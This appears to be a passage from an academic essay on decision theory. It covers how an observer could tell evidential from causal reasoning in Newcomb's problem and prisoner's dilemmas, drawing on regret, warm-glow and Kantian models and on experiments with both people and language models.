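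The accuracy q in the formula must also reflect the agent's own credences, so that 2q − 1 is the agent's credence in a full box given one-boxing minus the credence in a full box given two-boxing. Neal shows how q can then differ from the predictor's record. Suppose that everyone chooses at random, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart. Its forecasts are right 80 percent of the time. But a person who has settled on a probability of 0.8 already knows that the predictor expects one box, so her eventual choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Under EDT, she will take both boxes if the random device leaves her free to reconsider.

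Ellery Eells used a similar idea to argue that EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the forecast and the choice, and the agent already knows what they are, then the choice gives the agent no further evidence about the forecast. The difference in credences is then zero, so T* equals b under either rule, and choice data of this kind can't distinguish the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that some agents don't know their beliefs and desires that well, or don't know how these lead to a choice. An observer who knows the agent's credences, as we have assumed, can check whether the agent is in this position.

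The assumption that every dollar has the same value matters because, without it, a CDT agent with a fixed bonus for one-boxing can respond to the predictor's accuracy much as Edith does. Suppose that the agent has a utility of √x for x dollars, gets a bonus of 10 units for one-boxing, and is 90 percent confident that it will take one box. The extra $1,000 is worth 31.6 units if the opaque box is empty, but only 0.5 if it is full. At an accuracy of 0.5, the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the box is full, so the extra money is worth 16.1 units on average, which is more than the bonus, and the agent takes both boxes. At an accuracy of 0.99, the credence rises to 0.892, the extra money is worth only 3.9 units on average, and the agent takes one box.

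An observer who knows the agent's credences and has measured u can allow for this effect. Rewarding the agent with lottery tickets for a single prize is simpler and removes the effect, because an expected-utility maximizer values each additional ticket equally.

### A bonus that depends on the prize or the accuracy

A bonus might reasonably change with the size of the prize. For someone who takes one box to show trust in the predictor, the gesture may be grander when a million dollars is involved than when ten thousand is. The formula then becomes

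T* = b(M) + λ(2q − 1)M

where b(M) can be any function of the prize. An observer who varied only the prize could now be misled. At an accuracy of 0.99, a CDT agent whose bonus is always 98 percent of the prize would switch at the same amounts as Edith. But if the accuracy falls to 0.6 and the prize stays at a million, Edith's switching point drops to $200,000, while the other agent's stays at $980,000. The earlier formula for λ still works, because it compares two accuracies with the same prize and b(M) cancels out.

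Economists face a similar problem when they try to measure patience. A *discount factor* is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains if the person has to wait one period for it. Someone who keeps an old machine may care little about future savings, or may care about them but find replacing the machine unpleasant. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) reports that John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not determine the discount factor without additional restrictions. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choices alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs if preferences are unrestricted.

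A common way to recover a person's discount factor is to find something that changes their expected future utility but not their current utility. The predictor's accuracy has the same role in the formula for T*, since it changes what one-boxing indicates but not the bonus. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) prove that this method is weaker than economists had supposed, because it narrows the discount factor to a finite set that may contain more than one value. For instance, suppose that a change adds 1 to a person's utility one period from now and subtracts 1 two periods from now. With a discount factor of β, this is worth β − β² today. An observer who found that it was worth 0.21 could not tell whether β was 0.3 or 0.7. The formula for T* avoids this ambiguity because λ is not raised to any power, so each pair of measurements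 gives a single value of λ.

Abbring and Daljord also show that restrictions of this kind limit which choices are possible, so choice data can sometimes contradict them. Here, if the bonus doesn't depend on accuracy, T* must rise by equal amounts when accuracy goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9. An agent whose T* rose over the first interval but not the second would violate the restriction, assuming the observer was right about its credences and the value of money.

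The bonus can instead depend on accuracy and not on the prize. Some people may enjoy going along with a skilled predictor, whatever is in the boxes. The observer then holds the accuracy fixed and varies the prize. It is even possible to recover λ when the bonus depends on both, if it is the sum of one part that depends on accuracy and another that depends on the prize. Suppose that a CDT agent gets $4,000 of enjoyment from one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.99 and $500 at 0.6, plus $10,000 if the prize is a million and $1,000 if it is ten thousand. These are the switching points:

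| | Accuracy 0.99, prize $1,000,000 | Accuracy 0.99, prize $10,000 | Accuracy 0.6, prize $1,000,000 | Accuracy 0.6, prize $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with two-part bonus | $14,000 | $5,000 | $10,500 | $1,500 |
| EDT without bonus | $980,000 | $9,800 | $200,000 | $2,000 |

For the CDT agent, the larger prize raises T* by $9,000 at either accuracy. For the EDT agent, it raises T* by $970,200 at the higher accuracy and by $198,000 at the lower. These two increases differ by $772,200. Dividing that difference by 2 × 0.39 × $990,000 (twice the difference in accuracy times the difference in prizes) gives a λ of exactly 1. The same calculation gives 0 for the CDT agent.

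A bonus that depends on the amount in the clear box causes a different problem. Suppose that leaving money behind feels like restraint, and that this feeling is worth half of whatever the agent leaves. An agent with a λ of 0.5 would then take one box when

T < 0.5T + 0.5(2q − 1)M

This simplifies to T < (2q − 1)M, which is Edith's condition. An observer who allowed such bonuses could not measure λ but could still tell whether it was zero. If λ is zero and the bonus depends only on T, the agent's choice at a given T never changes with the accuracy.

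### Similar measurements on language models

Experiments with AI systems have produced data close to what these methods require. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them to maximize their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 point whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation gains them 2 points whatever they do themselves. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with T = 1 and M = 2.

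The researchers also told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. A CDT agent whose bonus was fixed, or varied only with the payoffs, would have cooperated at every level of similarity or at none. So under either restriction, these six models give some weight to what their acts indicate. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity and not at all above that. No value of λ fits this pattern if more similarity always means a closer connection between the acts.

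Multiplying the payoffs can test for a fixed bonus for cooperating, because such a bonus should matter less at higher stakes. Suppose that an EDT agent expects the other player to copy its decision with a probability equal to the similarity score, and otherwise to defect. If it also values the act of cooperating at half a point, it will start to cooperate at 25 percent similarity with the original payoffs, and at 47.5 percent when they are multiplied by 10. Kundu and colleagues multiplied every payoff by 3 or by 10 and found that the models behaved much as before, which suggests that the models had no large bonus of a fixed number of points.

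In another variation, the researchers made cooperation more valuable to the other player without changing how many points the cooperator gives up, which amounts to raising M. An EDT agent with the expectations just described and no bonus would switch to cooperating at 50 percent in the original game, at 20 percent when mutual cooperation yields 5 points, and at 10 percent when it yields 10. Three of the five models retested almost always cooperated by 10 to 30 percent.

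λ is harder to measure for these models because nobody knows exactly what credences they form from a similarity score. If a model expects to be copied with a probability equal to the score, switching at 70 percent in the original game implies a λ of about 0.7. An EDT agent that reads the score as the probability that both players will do the same thing would switch at 75 percent, so on that interpretation the data would fit a λ of 1. But that agent would need 60 percent similarity to switch when mutual cooperation was worth 5 points, and the models switched well below that. Kundu and colleagues found both interpretations in the models' written reasoning.

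Some models also responded to scores that carried no information. When the researchers said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored these scores but sometimes cooperated at 100 percent. Gemma stopped cooperating at almost every level when the prompt gave the same information as the percentage by which the players differed. These models may have formed mistaken beliefs about the other player, or high similarity may have made cooperating more attractive in itself, in which case the bonus would depend on the quantity that the researchers were varying to measure λ.

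### A bonus that depends on accuracy and the prize together

If the bonus can be any function of both accuracy and the prize, the formula becomes

T* = b(q, M) + λ(2q − 1)M

An observer can measure T* for every accuracy and every prize and still learn nothing about λ, because any value of λ fits the measurements if b(q, M) is set to T* − λ(2q − 1)M. For example, Edith's choices fit a λ of 1 with no bonus, a λ of 0 with a bonus of (2q − 1)M, and a λ of one half with a bonus half that large.

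Published results support this. Baccelli called the corresponding problem about beliefs hopeless because an observer can change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to compensate, separately for each act, so comparing acts provides no check. Theorems that construct probabilities and utilities from preferences do not provide a check either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a very general theorem of this kind, which James Joyce proved in 1999, yields CDT or EDT depending on how one interprets the probability in its formula.

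Richer data can help if some restriction on utility remains. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) considers people who plan which action to take and which bets to accept, depending on the information they receive. In his model, probabilities depend on the action and utilities depend on its effects, and the choices determine a unique set of beliefs. An observer of Newcomb's problem could also ask for plans that depend on information about the forecast, but these plans would help recover λ only if the bonus did not change with the information.

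### Regret over a likely million

The observer therefore needs a reason to exclude bonuses that depend on accuracy and the prize together. Regret seems to depend on both in this way, so the observer probably can't exclude such bonuses by claiming that nobody has feelings like that.

Rita follows CDT. She knows that if she takes both boxes, she will keep thinking about the million that one-boxers usually take home. Her probability of getting the million would be 1 − q, while a one-boxer's is q, a difference of (2q − 1)M in expected money. If each dollar of this difference causes her regret worth r dollars, she will take one box whenever T is less than r(2q − 1)M. If r is 1, she chooses exactly as Edith does. Her regret increases with the probability that a one-boxer gets the million and with the size of the prize, and both seem natural.

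Rita's regret comes from comparing herself with people who chose differently and who mostly faced a full box. The regret theories applied to Allais's choices instead compare the options' payoffs in the same state. By that comparison, only one-boxing causes regret, and it always does. As a CDT agent, Rita doesn't believe that taking one box would have put the million there, so her feeling is closer to envy, or to disappointment at being the sort of person for whom the predictor leaves the box empty. A person can have such feelings without thinking they are a good guide to what she should have done.

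Whether Rita matches Edith depends on the details. If she feels regret only when she finds the opaque box empty, and her credence that it is empty is 0.5, then regret worth R dollars lowers the CDT score of two-boxing by R/2. If R were always $1,000,000, she would switch at $500,000 whatever the predictor's accuracy, even if the predictor were tossing a coin. To match Edith, R would have to be $1,960,000 at an accuracy of 0.99 and $400,000 at 0.6. It makes some sense for her to regret an empty box more when the predictor is better, because the result is then less a matter of luck. Baccelli doubts that utilities like this one, which depend on the act and the state in combination, have any clear interpretation, but Rita's regret at an empty box seems clear enough.

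She might also take some comfort from the money in the clear box. If she feels regret only over the difference between (2q − 1)M and T, she takes one box when

T < [r / (1 + r)] · (2q − 1)M

If r is 1, she switches at $490,000 instead of $980,000. Even if each dollar of difference caused regret worth nine dollars, she would switch at $882,000. The same formula applies to a CDT agent that enjoys expecting to be rich, with r as the pleasure of expecting a dollar. Neither agent can match Edith exactly, however strong the feeling. Only a version of Rita who ignores the clear box can match her, and only if each dollar of difference causes regret worth exactly one dollar.

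An observer can use this need for an exact match as evidence. Suppose the observer initially thinks Rita's kind of regret, with no comfort from the clear box, is as likely as EDT, and that every value of r between 0 and 2 is equally likely. The observer then measures T* without a bonus in many problems and finds that λ is between 0.99 and 1.01. An EDT agent was certain to produce this result, while the regretful agent had only a 1 percent chance, so the odds are now 100 to 1 in favor of EDT. The argument is weaker if there is reason to expect regret to match the loss dollar for dollar. And if λ had instead been 0.4, the observer could not have told a CDT agent with moderate regret from an agent that mixes the two rules.

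Although psychology therefore doesn't justify excluding every bonus that depends on accuracy and the prize together, it makes an exact copy of EDT unlikely. This is enough to favor one explanation, even though the choices alone do not identify λ. The table below lists what an observer can recover under each restriction. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's credences and, except in the first row, that every dollar has the same value.

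| Restriction on utility | Data needed | What the observer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Depends only on money, and more is better | One choice | One-boxing rules out CDT; two-boxing rules out EDT only if q is above the agent's q* |
| Fixed bonus | T* at two accuracies, or for two prizes at an accuracy other than 0.5 | b and λ |
| Bonus may vary with the prize | T* at two accuracies for the same prize | λ, and the bonus for that prize |
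| Bonus may vary with accuracy | T* for two prizes at the same accuracy, other than 0.5 | λ, and the bonus at that accuracy |
| Bonus is a sum of a part for accuracy and a part for the prize | T* for two prizes at each of two accuracies | λ, and the total bonus in each problem |
| Bonus may vary with the amount in the clear box | Choices at the same T as accuracy changes | Whether λ is zero, if the choice changes; not its size |
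| Bonus may vary with accuracy and the prize in any way | No set of T* values is enough | Neither b nor λ |

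## A theorem for prisoner's dilemmas and the size of the bonus it requires

So far, the observer has started with a formula for the agent's score and used choices to measure its parts. An observer can also start with patterns in the choices and work out which formula they imply. In *Magical thinking* (2017), the economists Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski do this for the prisoner's dilemma. They prove that people's choices meet five conditions if and only if each person chooses as though the other player might copy them. They also argue that a warm glow from cooperating explains the same choices poorly, because the glow would have to vary between games in strange ways.

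### Players who act as if others will copy them

Daley and Sadowski write the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma with four numbers. The table shows what the player in the rows receives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | r | p − y |
| Player defects | r + x | p |

Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, so r is greater than p. A player gains x by defecting if her partner cooperates, and y by defecting if her partner defects. Both of these temptations are positive. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, r is $1,000,000, p is $1,000, and x and y are both $1,000.

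Each player has a number α between 0 and 1. She evaluates her acts as if her partner will do whatever she does with probability α, and will otherwise choose independently. If P is the probability that a partner who chooses independently will defect, the values of cooperating (c) and defecting (d) are

V(c) = αr + (1 − α)[P(p − y) + (1 − P)r]

V(d) = αp + (1 − α)[Pp + (1 − P)(r + x)]

Subtracting one from the other shows that she cooperates when

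α(r − p) > (1 − α)[(1 − P)x + Py]

The expression in square brackets is the amount she expects to give up by cooperating with an independent partner. If α is 0.2 and r − p is 10, she cooperates when this amount is below 2.5. A player whose α is 0 always defects, and one whose α is 1 always cooperates.

The model also determines P. All players have the same belief about how α varies in the population. In equilibrium, players whose α is above some cutoff cooperate and those below it defect, so P is the share of the population that players believe is below the cutoff.

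Daley and Sadowski use *magical thinking* for the belief that one's own choice influences someone else to choose the same way, and they treat it as an error. An observer who knows the agent's causal beliefs can rule out that she is a CDT player making this error. But the equations also describe a player who knows she has no influence and treats her choice as evidence of what a similar person will do. Daley and Sadowski acknowledge that evidential reasoning is "observationally equivalent" to magical thinking in these games. For an EDT agent, α is her credence that her partner will cooperate if she does, minus her credence that her partner will cooperate if she doesn't. The corresponding difference in Newcomb's problem is 2q − 1 for a predictor with accuracy q, so an accuracy of 0.6 gives an α of 0.2.

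### Five conditions on choices

The theorem applies to a particular kind of data. For each player and every possible prisoner's dilemma, the observer knows which act the player prefers when she plays once against an anonymous partner. Daley and Sadowski impose five conditions, or axioms:

- *Invariance:* multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change a player's preference.
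- *Continuity:* as x and y change gradually, a player does not jump from strictly preferring one act to strictly preferring the other.
- *Monotonicity:* if a player is willing to defect, she strictly prefers to defect after either temptation increases and the other does not fall.
- *Convexity:* if a player strictly prefers to defect in two games with the same r and p, she also does so in any game whose temptations are a weighted average of theirs. The same holds for cooperating.
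- *Interplayer sensitivity:* if one player defects at lower temptations than another, her choice also depends more on x, relative to y, when she is close to switching.

The last condition is new to this kind of theory. Suppose one player stops cooperating while the temptations are still small. Most others still cooperate in those games, so she cares mainly about x, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Another player keeps cooperating until the temptations are large. Many others defect in those games, so y matters more to her.

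Daley and Sadowski prove that choices satisfy all five axioms exactly when their model can reproduce them, provided the players' shared belief about α does not put too many people at nearly the same value. If it did, then in some games where y is larger than x, those people might all cooperate if they expected each other to cooperate and all defect if they expected each other to defect, so the model would not give a single prediction.

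The theorem also says that the choices determine each player's α uniquely. To find it, an observer can use invariance to rescale the payoffs so that r − p equals 1, and then look at games in which x and y are equal. Cooperating costs x in these games whatever the partner does, so P drops out. The player is indifferent when

x = α/(1 − α)

A player who switches at x = 0.25 therefore has an α of 0.2. The observer needs one more measurement to find P. Whenever this player is indifferent, she is herself at the cutoff, so P is the same in all such games. Suppose she is also indifferent when x is 0.05 and y is 0.55. Then 0.05(1 − P) + 0.55P must equal 0.25, so P is 0.4. Together, α and P are enough to predict her choice in every other prisoner's dilemma.

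### Altruism and fixed bonuses

A player who cares about her partner's payoff may also cooperate. In *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016), Daley and Sadowski examine standard models of altruism, aversion to inequality, and reciprocity. They prove that some groups of players in such a model violate the axioms unless everyone in the model always defects.

The most altruistic person in a population shows why. Suppose she values each point for her partner at half a point for herself, and let r be 1, p be 0, and x and y both be 1. Everyone else is less altruistic and defects. If she cooperates, she loses 1 and her partner gets 2, which is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 to her. Mutual defection is also worth 0, so she is indifferent. If x rises to 1.5, her partner gets 2.5 when she cooperates, so cooperating is worth 0.25 to her and she strictly prefers it. Raising the temptation to defect has made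 her cooperate, which violates monotonicity.

A warm glow of fixed size does much better. When r − p is 1, a CDT player with a bonus of b for cooperating chooses exactly like a player whose α is b/(1 + b). The four axioms other than invariance apply only to games with this scaling, so a fixed bonus can satisfy all four. But it still violates invariance, because a fixed bonus matters less when the stakes are higher.

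The theorem therefore excludes fixed bonuses only if invariance is true of people. Daley and Sadowski cite experiments in which changing the stakes had little effect on people, as Kundu and colleagues found with language models. Invariance is less obvious over a wider range of stakes. Someone might cooperate at a cost of twenty cents because it feels good and still refuse at a cost of $20,000, even if the value of mutual cooperation had grown in the same proportion.

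### A bonus that grows with the stakes

If invariance does hold, a CDT player can copy the model only with a bonus that varies between games. She cooperates when her bonus exceeds the expected cost, (1 − P)x + Py. Comparing this with the condition for a player who expects her partner to copy her gives

b = (α/(1 − α))(r − p)

When α is 0.2 and r − p is 10, the bonus is 2.5. In the game with Newcomb's payoffs, the same α requires a bonus of $249,750, although cooperating costs only $1,000.

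Daley and Sadowski think a warm glow could not plausibly follow this formula. The temptations x and y do not appear in it, so the player would feel equally good whether she resisted a large temptation or a tiny one. Yet the feeling would have to grow in proportion to r − p, and they see nothing in the idea of a warm glow that would explain this.

Their point about temptations is slightly too strong, because a different bonus gives the same choices:

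b′ = α(r − p) + α[(1 − P)x + Py]

In the example, this bonus is 2 plus a fifth of the expected cost, so it exceeds the cost whenever the cost is below 2.5. Part of the glow would then come from making a sacrifice, which is easier to believe. In the game with Newcomb's payoffs, b′ equals α times $1,000,000, or (2q − 1)M in the earlier notation. The bonus can therefore rise with the temptations, but in the example it would still be about 2 for a player with almost no temptation to defect, and most of it would still depend on r − p.

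Daley and Sadowski's other example is the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. Say that going together is worth 3 to the person whose favorite event it is and 2 to the other, and that going to different events is worth 0 to both. In their model, the two people choose the same act if each goes to their own favorite event or each goes to the other's favorite. Either way they end up at different events and get 0, so expecting to choose alike gives neither person a reason to prefer one act, and the matching bonus is zero.

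Now suppose that a person alone at their own favorite event gets 0.1. Both players then do slightly better if they both insist on their favorites than if they both give way. To match an α of 0.2, a CDT player needs a bonus of 0.025 for insisting. If being alone at the other person's favorite event is worth 0.1 instead, she needs the same bonus for giving way. The two games are almost identical, but the warm glow has moved from one act to the other. Daley and Sadowski find this hard to interpret. However, the glow shrinks gradually to zero as the two games approach each other, so the puzzle is why either act should produce it.

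### A Kantian reason for the same bonus

One possible answer is that the player cares about what would happen if others acted as she does. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe people who combine this motive with self-interest. Let π(s, t) be a player's own payoff when she uses strategy s and her partner uses strategy t. In a working version of the paper, Alger and Weibull (2012) define the utility of *homo moralis* as

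U(s, t) = (1 − κ) · π(s, t) + κ · π(s, s)

The number κ is the player's *degree of morality*. When κ = 0, she maximizes her own payoff, and when κ = 1, she does whatever would give her the highest payoff if her partner did the same.

In a prisoner's dilemma, π(s, s) is r if she cooperates and p if she defects. Averaging U over what her partner may do gives

(1 − κ)[P(p − y) + (1 − P)r] + κr

for cooperating, which is V(c) with κ in place of α. The same substitution turns her utility for defecting into V(d). A player with a κ of 0.2 therefore cooperates in the same games as one with an α of 0.2, and a CDT player could copy either of them with the same bonus.

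The player doesn't need to believe that anyone will copy her. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, call κ "a preference parameter, not a belief". Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, compare the two models and see it as an advantage of theirs that it doesn't rely on false beliefs. The player gives her partner's acts the same probabilities whatever she does, as CDT requires, and the Kantian part of her utility favors cooperating.

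This value explains the features that seemed strange in a warm glow. The bonus grows with r − p because r − p is how much better off she would be if both players cooperated than if both defected. It need not depend on x and y because nobody exploits anyone when both players do the same thing. In the battle of the sexes, she leans toward whichever act would turn out better if both people chose it, and her preference is tiny if the difference is tiny.

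Under the formula, homo moralis can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even when κ is less than 1. For example, if r − p is 10, x and y are 1, and κ is 0.2, cooperating gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 in the Kantian term and loses only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in the selfish one. The formula therefore does not support the claim in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) that homo moralis behaves selfishly in this game unless κ is exactly 1.

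Fosgerau and Weibull's study of environmental taxes shows how this motive differs from a fixed warm glow. Suppose that buying a product causes 10 units of environmental harm, shared equally by a large population. A consumer with a κ of 0.2 will buy it only if it is worth at least 2 more to her than its price. Suppose the government then adds a tax of 10 and returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares. If she knows this, her moral reason not to buy disappears, because the revenue everyone would receive from more purchases by people like her would offset the harm. She then buys whenever the product is worth more to her than its price including tax. Someone who got a warm glow worth 2 from not buying would still buy only if the product were worth at least 2 more than that price.

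### How much of the objection remains

The Kantian player's utility is not outcome-only as defined here. If she cooperates, her partner defects and she gets nothing, her utility is 0.2r, which is 2 if mutual cooperation would have paid 10 and 20 if it would have paid 100. She values the same result differently because of payoffs that nobody received, so her bonus for cooperating is problem-dependent. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) classes homo moralis as outcome-based when the payoffs are monetary, which makes sense if the label means that a theorist can calculate her utility from the money at stake.

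Problem-dependent utilities are suspicious mainly because an observer can adjust them to fit anything. The Kantian utility leaves little room for adjustment, because an observer who has measured κ in one prisoner's dilemma must use the same value in all the others and in the battle of the sexes. The Kantian account therefore predicts as much as Daley and Sadowski's model does in these games. Daley and Sadowski prefer magical thinking to other Kantian theories partly because it lets people differ in how strongly they depart from standard behavior, but κ can also differ between people. Some of those theories, such as John Roemer's, change the rule for choosing rather than the preferences.

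Their objection is still a good argument against a fixed warm glow, if invariance holds, and against a variable one that has no explanation. It does not show that cooperators use a different decision rule. The theorem makes α unique only among descriptions that have the form of their model, and Savage's theorem has a similar limit. An α of 0.2 could measure a false belief about influence, the evidence that an act provides, or a Kantian value. The laboratory experiments they cite against warm glow are a separate argument.

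The Kantian account also depends on whether people have such a value and how stable it is. Fosgerau and Weibull report laboratory estimates of κ with a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.14. At the mean, the bonus would be about 15 percent of r − p.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe found signs that κ may depend on how experimenters describe a choice. Participants could take a gain that cost another person money. In half of the decisions, the instructions pointed out that each participant was equally likely to have either role. A Kantian who thinks about this will also count κ times the other person's loss, because she could have been the one to suffer it. Participants took the gain less often when the instructions mentioned this equal chance, as the theory predicts. But they took it more often when the experimenters described it as selling a defective good than when the description was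 neutral, and the estimates of κ differed between the two descriptions, in some cases by a lot. If wording can change κ, a measurement from one setting may not predict choices in another.

### Where the Kantian and the evidential reasoner part

The values of κ and α match exactly only when players choose one act or the other. Alger and Weibull point out that if homo moralis randomizes, her utility is quadratic in her own probabilities. Suppose that κ is 0.5, r is 1, p is 0, x is 2 and y is 1, and that half of all partners defect. Compared with defecting, cooperating for certain adds 0.5 to the Kantian term and takes 0.75 from the selfish one, so she prefers to defect. But she does better still by cooperating with probability one quarter, because she imagines her partner randomizing separately with the same probability. Sometimes only one of them then cooperates, and their payoffs of 3 and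 −1 are as good on average as mutual cooperation.

A magical thinker with an α of 0.5 would simply defect. In *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking* (2014), an earlier version of their paper, Daley and Sadowski explain that players believe their act may influence others even if they choose it by randomizing. A magical thinker who cooperated because of a coin toss would think her partner more likely to cooperate too. An evidential reasoner might side with the Kantian here, because if two people think alike, one person's decision to toss a coin is evidence that the other will toss one, but not evidence of how the other coin will land. Randomizing could therefore help an observer recognize magical thinking, though it may not distinguish EDT from a Kantian value. When x equals y, the difference between the magical thinker and the Kantian disappears too, because the Kantian's utility is then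 linear in her probabilities.

The Kantian value is also much less useful for explaining one-boxing. A player in a prisoner's dilemma can ask what she would get if her partner followed the same principle. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is not choosing between one box and two, and other people's choices do not affect what is in her opaque box. Even if everyone else took one box, she would get $1,000 less by taking one than by taking both. Defining π(s, s) as the payoff when the forecast matches the act would make one-boxing worth $1,000,000 in the Kantian term and two-boxing $1,000, but this assumes that she cares about the payoff from a correct forecast, and Kant's principle gives her no reason to.

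In the prisoner's dilemma, the two explanations differ most clearly in the role they give to the players' similarity. If an EDT agent learns that her partner will choose by rolling a die, her own act is no longer evidence about her partner's, so her α falls to zero and she defects. A Kantian with a κ of 0.2 has as much reason to cooperate with this partner as with any other who is equally likely to defect. Her bonus depends on the payoffs but not on what her act indicates about her partner's, so an observer can tell which decision rule she follows by changing only the connection between the acts.

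Alger and Weibull's main result is a reason not to rely on a single measurement. They imagine a population in which people with the same preferences are more likely to meet. If a few newcomers with different preferences arrive, each meets another newcomer with some probability σ, even though newcomers are rare. When newcomers use strategy s and everyone else uses t, a newcomer's average payoff is

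(1 − σ) · π(s, t) + σ · π(s, s)

This is the utility of homo moralis with κ equal to σ. If the established population has that degree of morality, its members already choose the strategy that maximizes this expression, so newcomers cannot do better by choosing differently. Alger and Weibull prove that, under certain conditions, evolution favors this degree of morality.

An EDT agent who knew how people met in that population would also have an α of σ, because using the newcomers' strategy would raise the probability of meeting someone else who used it by σ. A Kantian could therefore match an evidential reasoner exactly in the environment where her preferences evolved. Evolution could produce this match, whereas an exact match with Rita's regret would have been a coincidence. But evolution would not change the Kantian's κ from one partner to the next, so to tell the two apart, the observer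 would have to give the same person partners of varying similarity.

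## Experiments that keep the act the same and change what it indicates

In a prisoner's dilemma, telling a player her partner's move before she chooses doesn't change the payoffs, but it changes what her choice can indicate. If she cooperates because she enjoys it, she still has that reason. If she follows EDT and cares only about her own payoff, she has no reason left to cooperate, because her choice can't be evidence about a move she already knows. The same is true if she cooperates because she thinks her choice influences her partner's. Psychologists and economists have tested this change and several related ones on people.

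### Learning the other player's move

The best-known test is in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), where Shafir and Tversky also reported their Newcomb experiment. Students played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each once, against a different opponent. In a typical game, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator got 25. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the experimenters sometimes told a player that she had been randomly selected for a bonus group, whose members learned the opponent's move before choosing.

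Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, review the results along with a 2006 replication by Busemeyer and Matthews. *Brainwave Phase Stability* gives figures for seven other games, which the last row averages. The table shows how often players cooperated:

| | Partner's move unknown | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
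| Original experiment | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| 2006 replication | 34% | 16% | 9% |
| Seven other games | 28% | 23% | 18% |

The original figures are very hard to explain with a fixed bonus. In the typical game, a player who cooperates gives up 10 points if her partner cooperates and 5 if her partner defects, so when she doesn't know her partner's move, she expects to lose between 5 and 10. A bonus large enough to make her cooperate then must be more than 5, so she should also cooperate after learning that her partner defected. The rate of cooperation after defection should therefore have been at least 37 percent, but it was 3 percent.

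A bonus that depends on the partner's move does little better. Suppose a CDT player enjoys cooperating with a cooperator but not with a defector. When she doesn't know the move, she averages each act's score over the two possible moves, so she will cooperate only if she would cooperate after learning at least one of them. Even if different players have different bonuses, the cooperation rate when the move is unknown can't exceed 16 + 3 = 19 percent. In about a quarter of cases, players defected whichever move they learned but cooperated when they didn't know the move, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

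The later results are weaker. In the replication, the rate with an unknown move still exceeds the sum of the other two, but by only 9 points. In the seven other games it is never above the sum, and in three of them it isn't above both of the other rates. A mixture of people with different but stable values could have produced those figures.

EDT explains the original pattern with a fairly weak connection between the players. Suppose a player thinks her partner has a 50 percent chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 36 percent chance if she defects. Her expected score is then 50 points for cooperating and 49.8 for defecting. Once she learns her partner's move, defecting scores more whichever move it was. A belief in causal influence gives the same results, so this experiment counts against a fixed bonus but doesn't distinguish EDT from a belief in causal influence.

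A CDT player could still produce the pattern if she valued trusting people, since she can trust her partner only while she doesn't know their move. If she thinks her partner has a 37 percent chance of cooperating, a trust bonus of 7 points is enough. But her utility would then depend on what she knows as well as on what both players do, so a theorist would have to count her ignorance as part of the outcome, and the sure-thing principle would no longer apply. She would also have to value trusting a stranger more than repaying a stranger who had cooperated, and she would turn down a free look at her partner's move.

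### Not thinking the choice through

Shafir and Tversky thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to consider each possibility in turn. On this view, a player who doesn't know her opponent's move may never notice that defecting pays more whichever move it is. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* describes a different proposal, in which uncertainty makes players attend less to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in their opponent's.

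If players fail to think ahead, reminding them to should change their choices. Busemeyer and colleagues discuss two experiments by Rachel Croson in which some players had to predict their partner's move before choosing. Cooperation fell from 77.5 to 55 percent in one experiment and from 62.5 to 42.5 percent in the other. The players still didn't know their partner's move, so their choices could indicate as much about it as before, and any bonus for cooperating should have stayed the same. A belief that their choices influenced the partner's move doesn't obviously predict the drop either.

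Asking for predictions had the opposite effect in an experiment by Mariana Blanco and colleagues, in which one player moved first and the other replied. It raised cooperation by first movers from 28 to 55 percent. A first mover who defected got 10 points, while one who cooperated got 14 if the other player cooperated and 7 if not. On average, first movers expected 51 percent of second movers to cooperate, so they could expect about 10.6 points from cooperating, slightly more than from defecting. In both sets of experiments, making a prediction moved people toward the act that paid more, as one would expect if some of them had not thought the game through.

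This makes it hard to infer a decision rule from these choices, because some cooperators may not have been following either rule. A utility function could explain Croson's results only if people enjoyed cooperating less after stating a prediction, and it is hard to see why they would.

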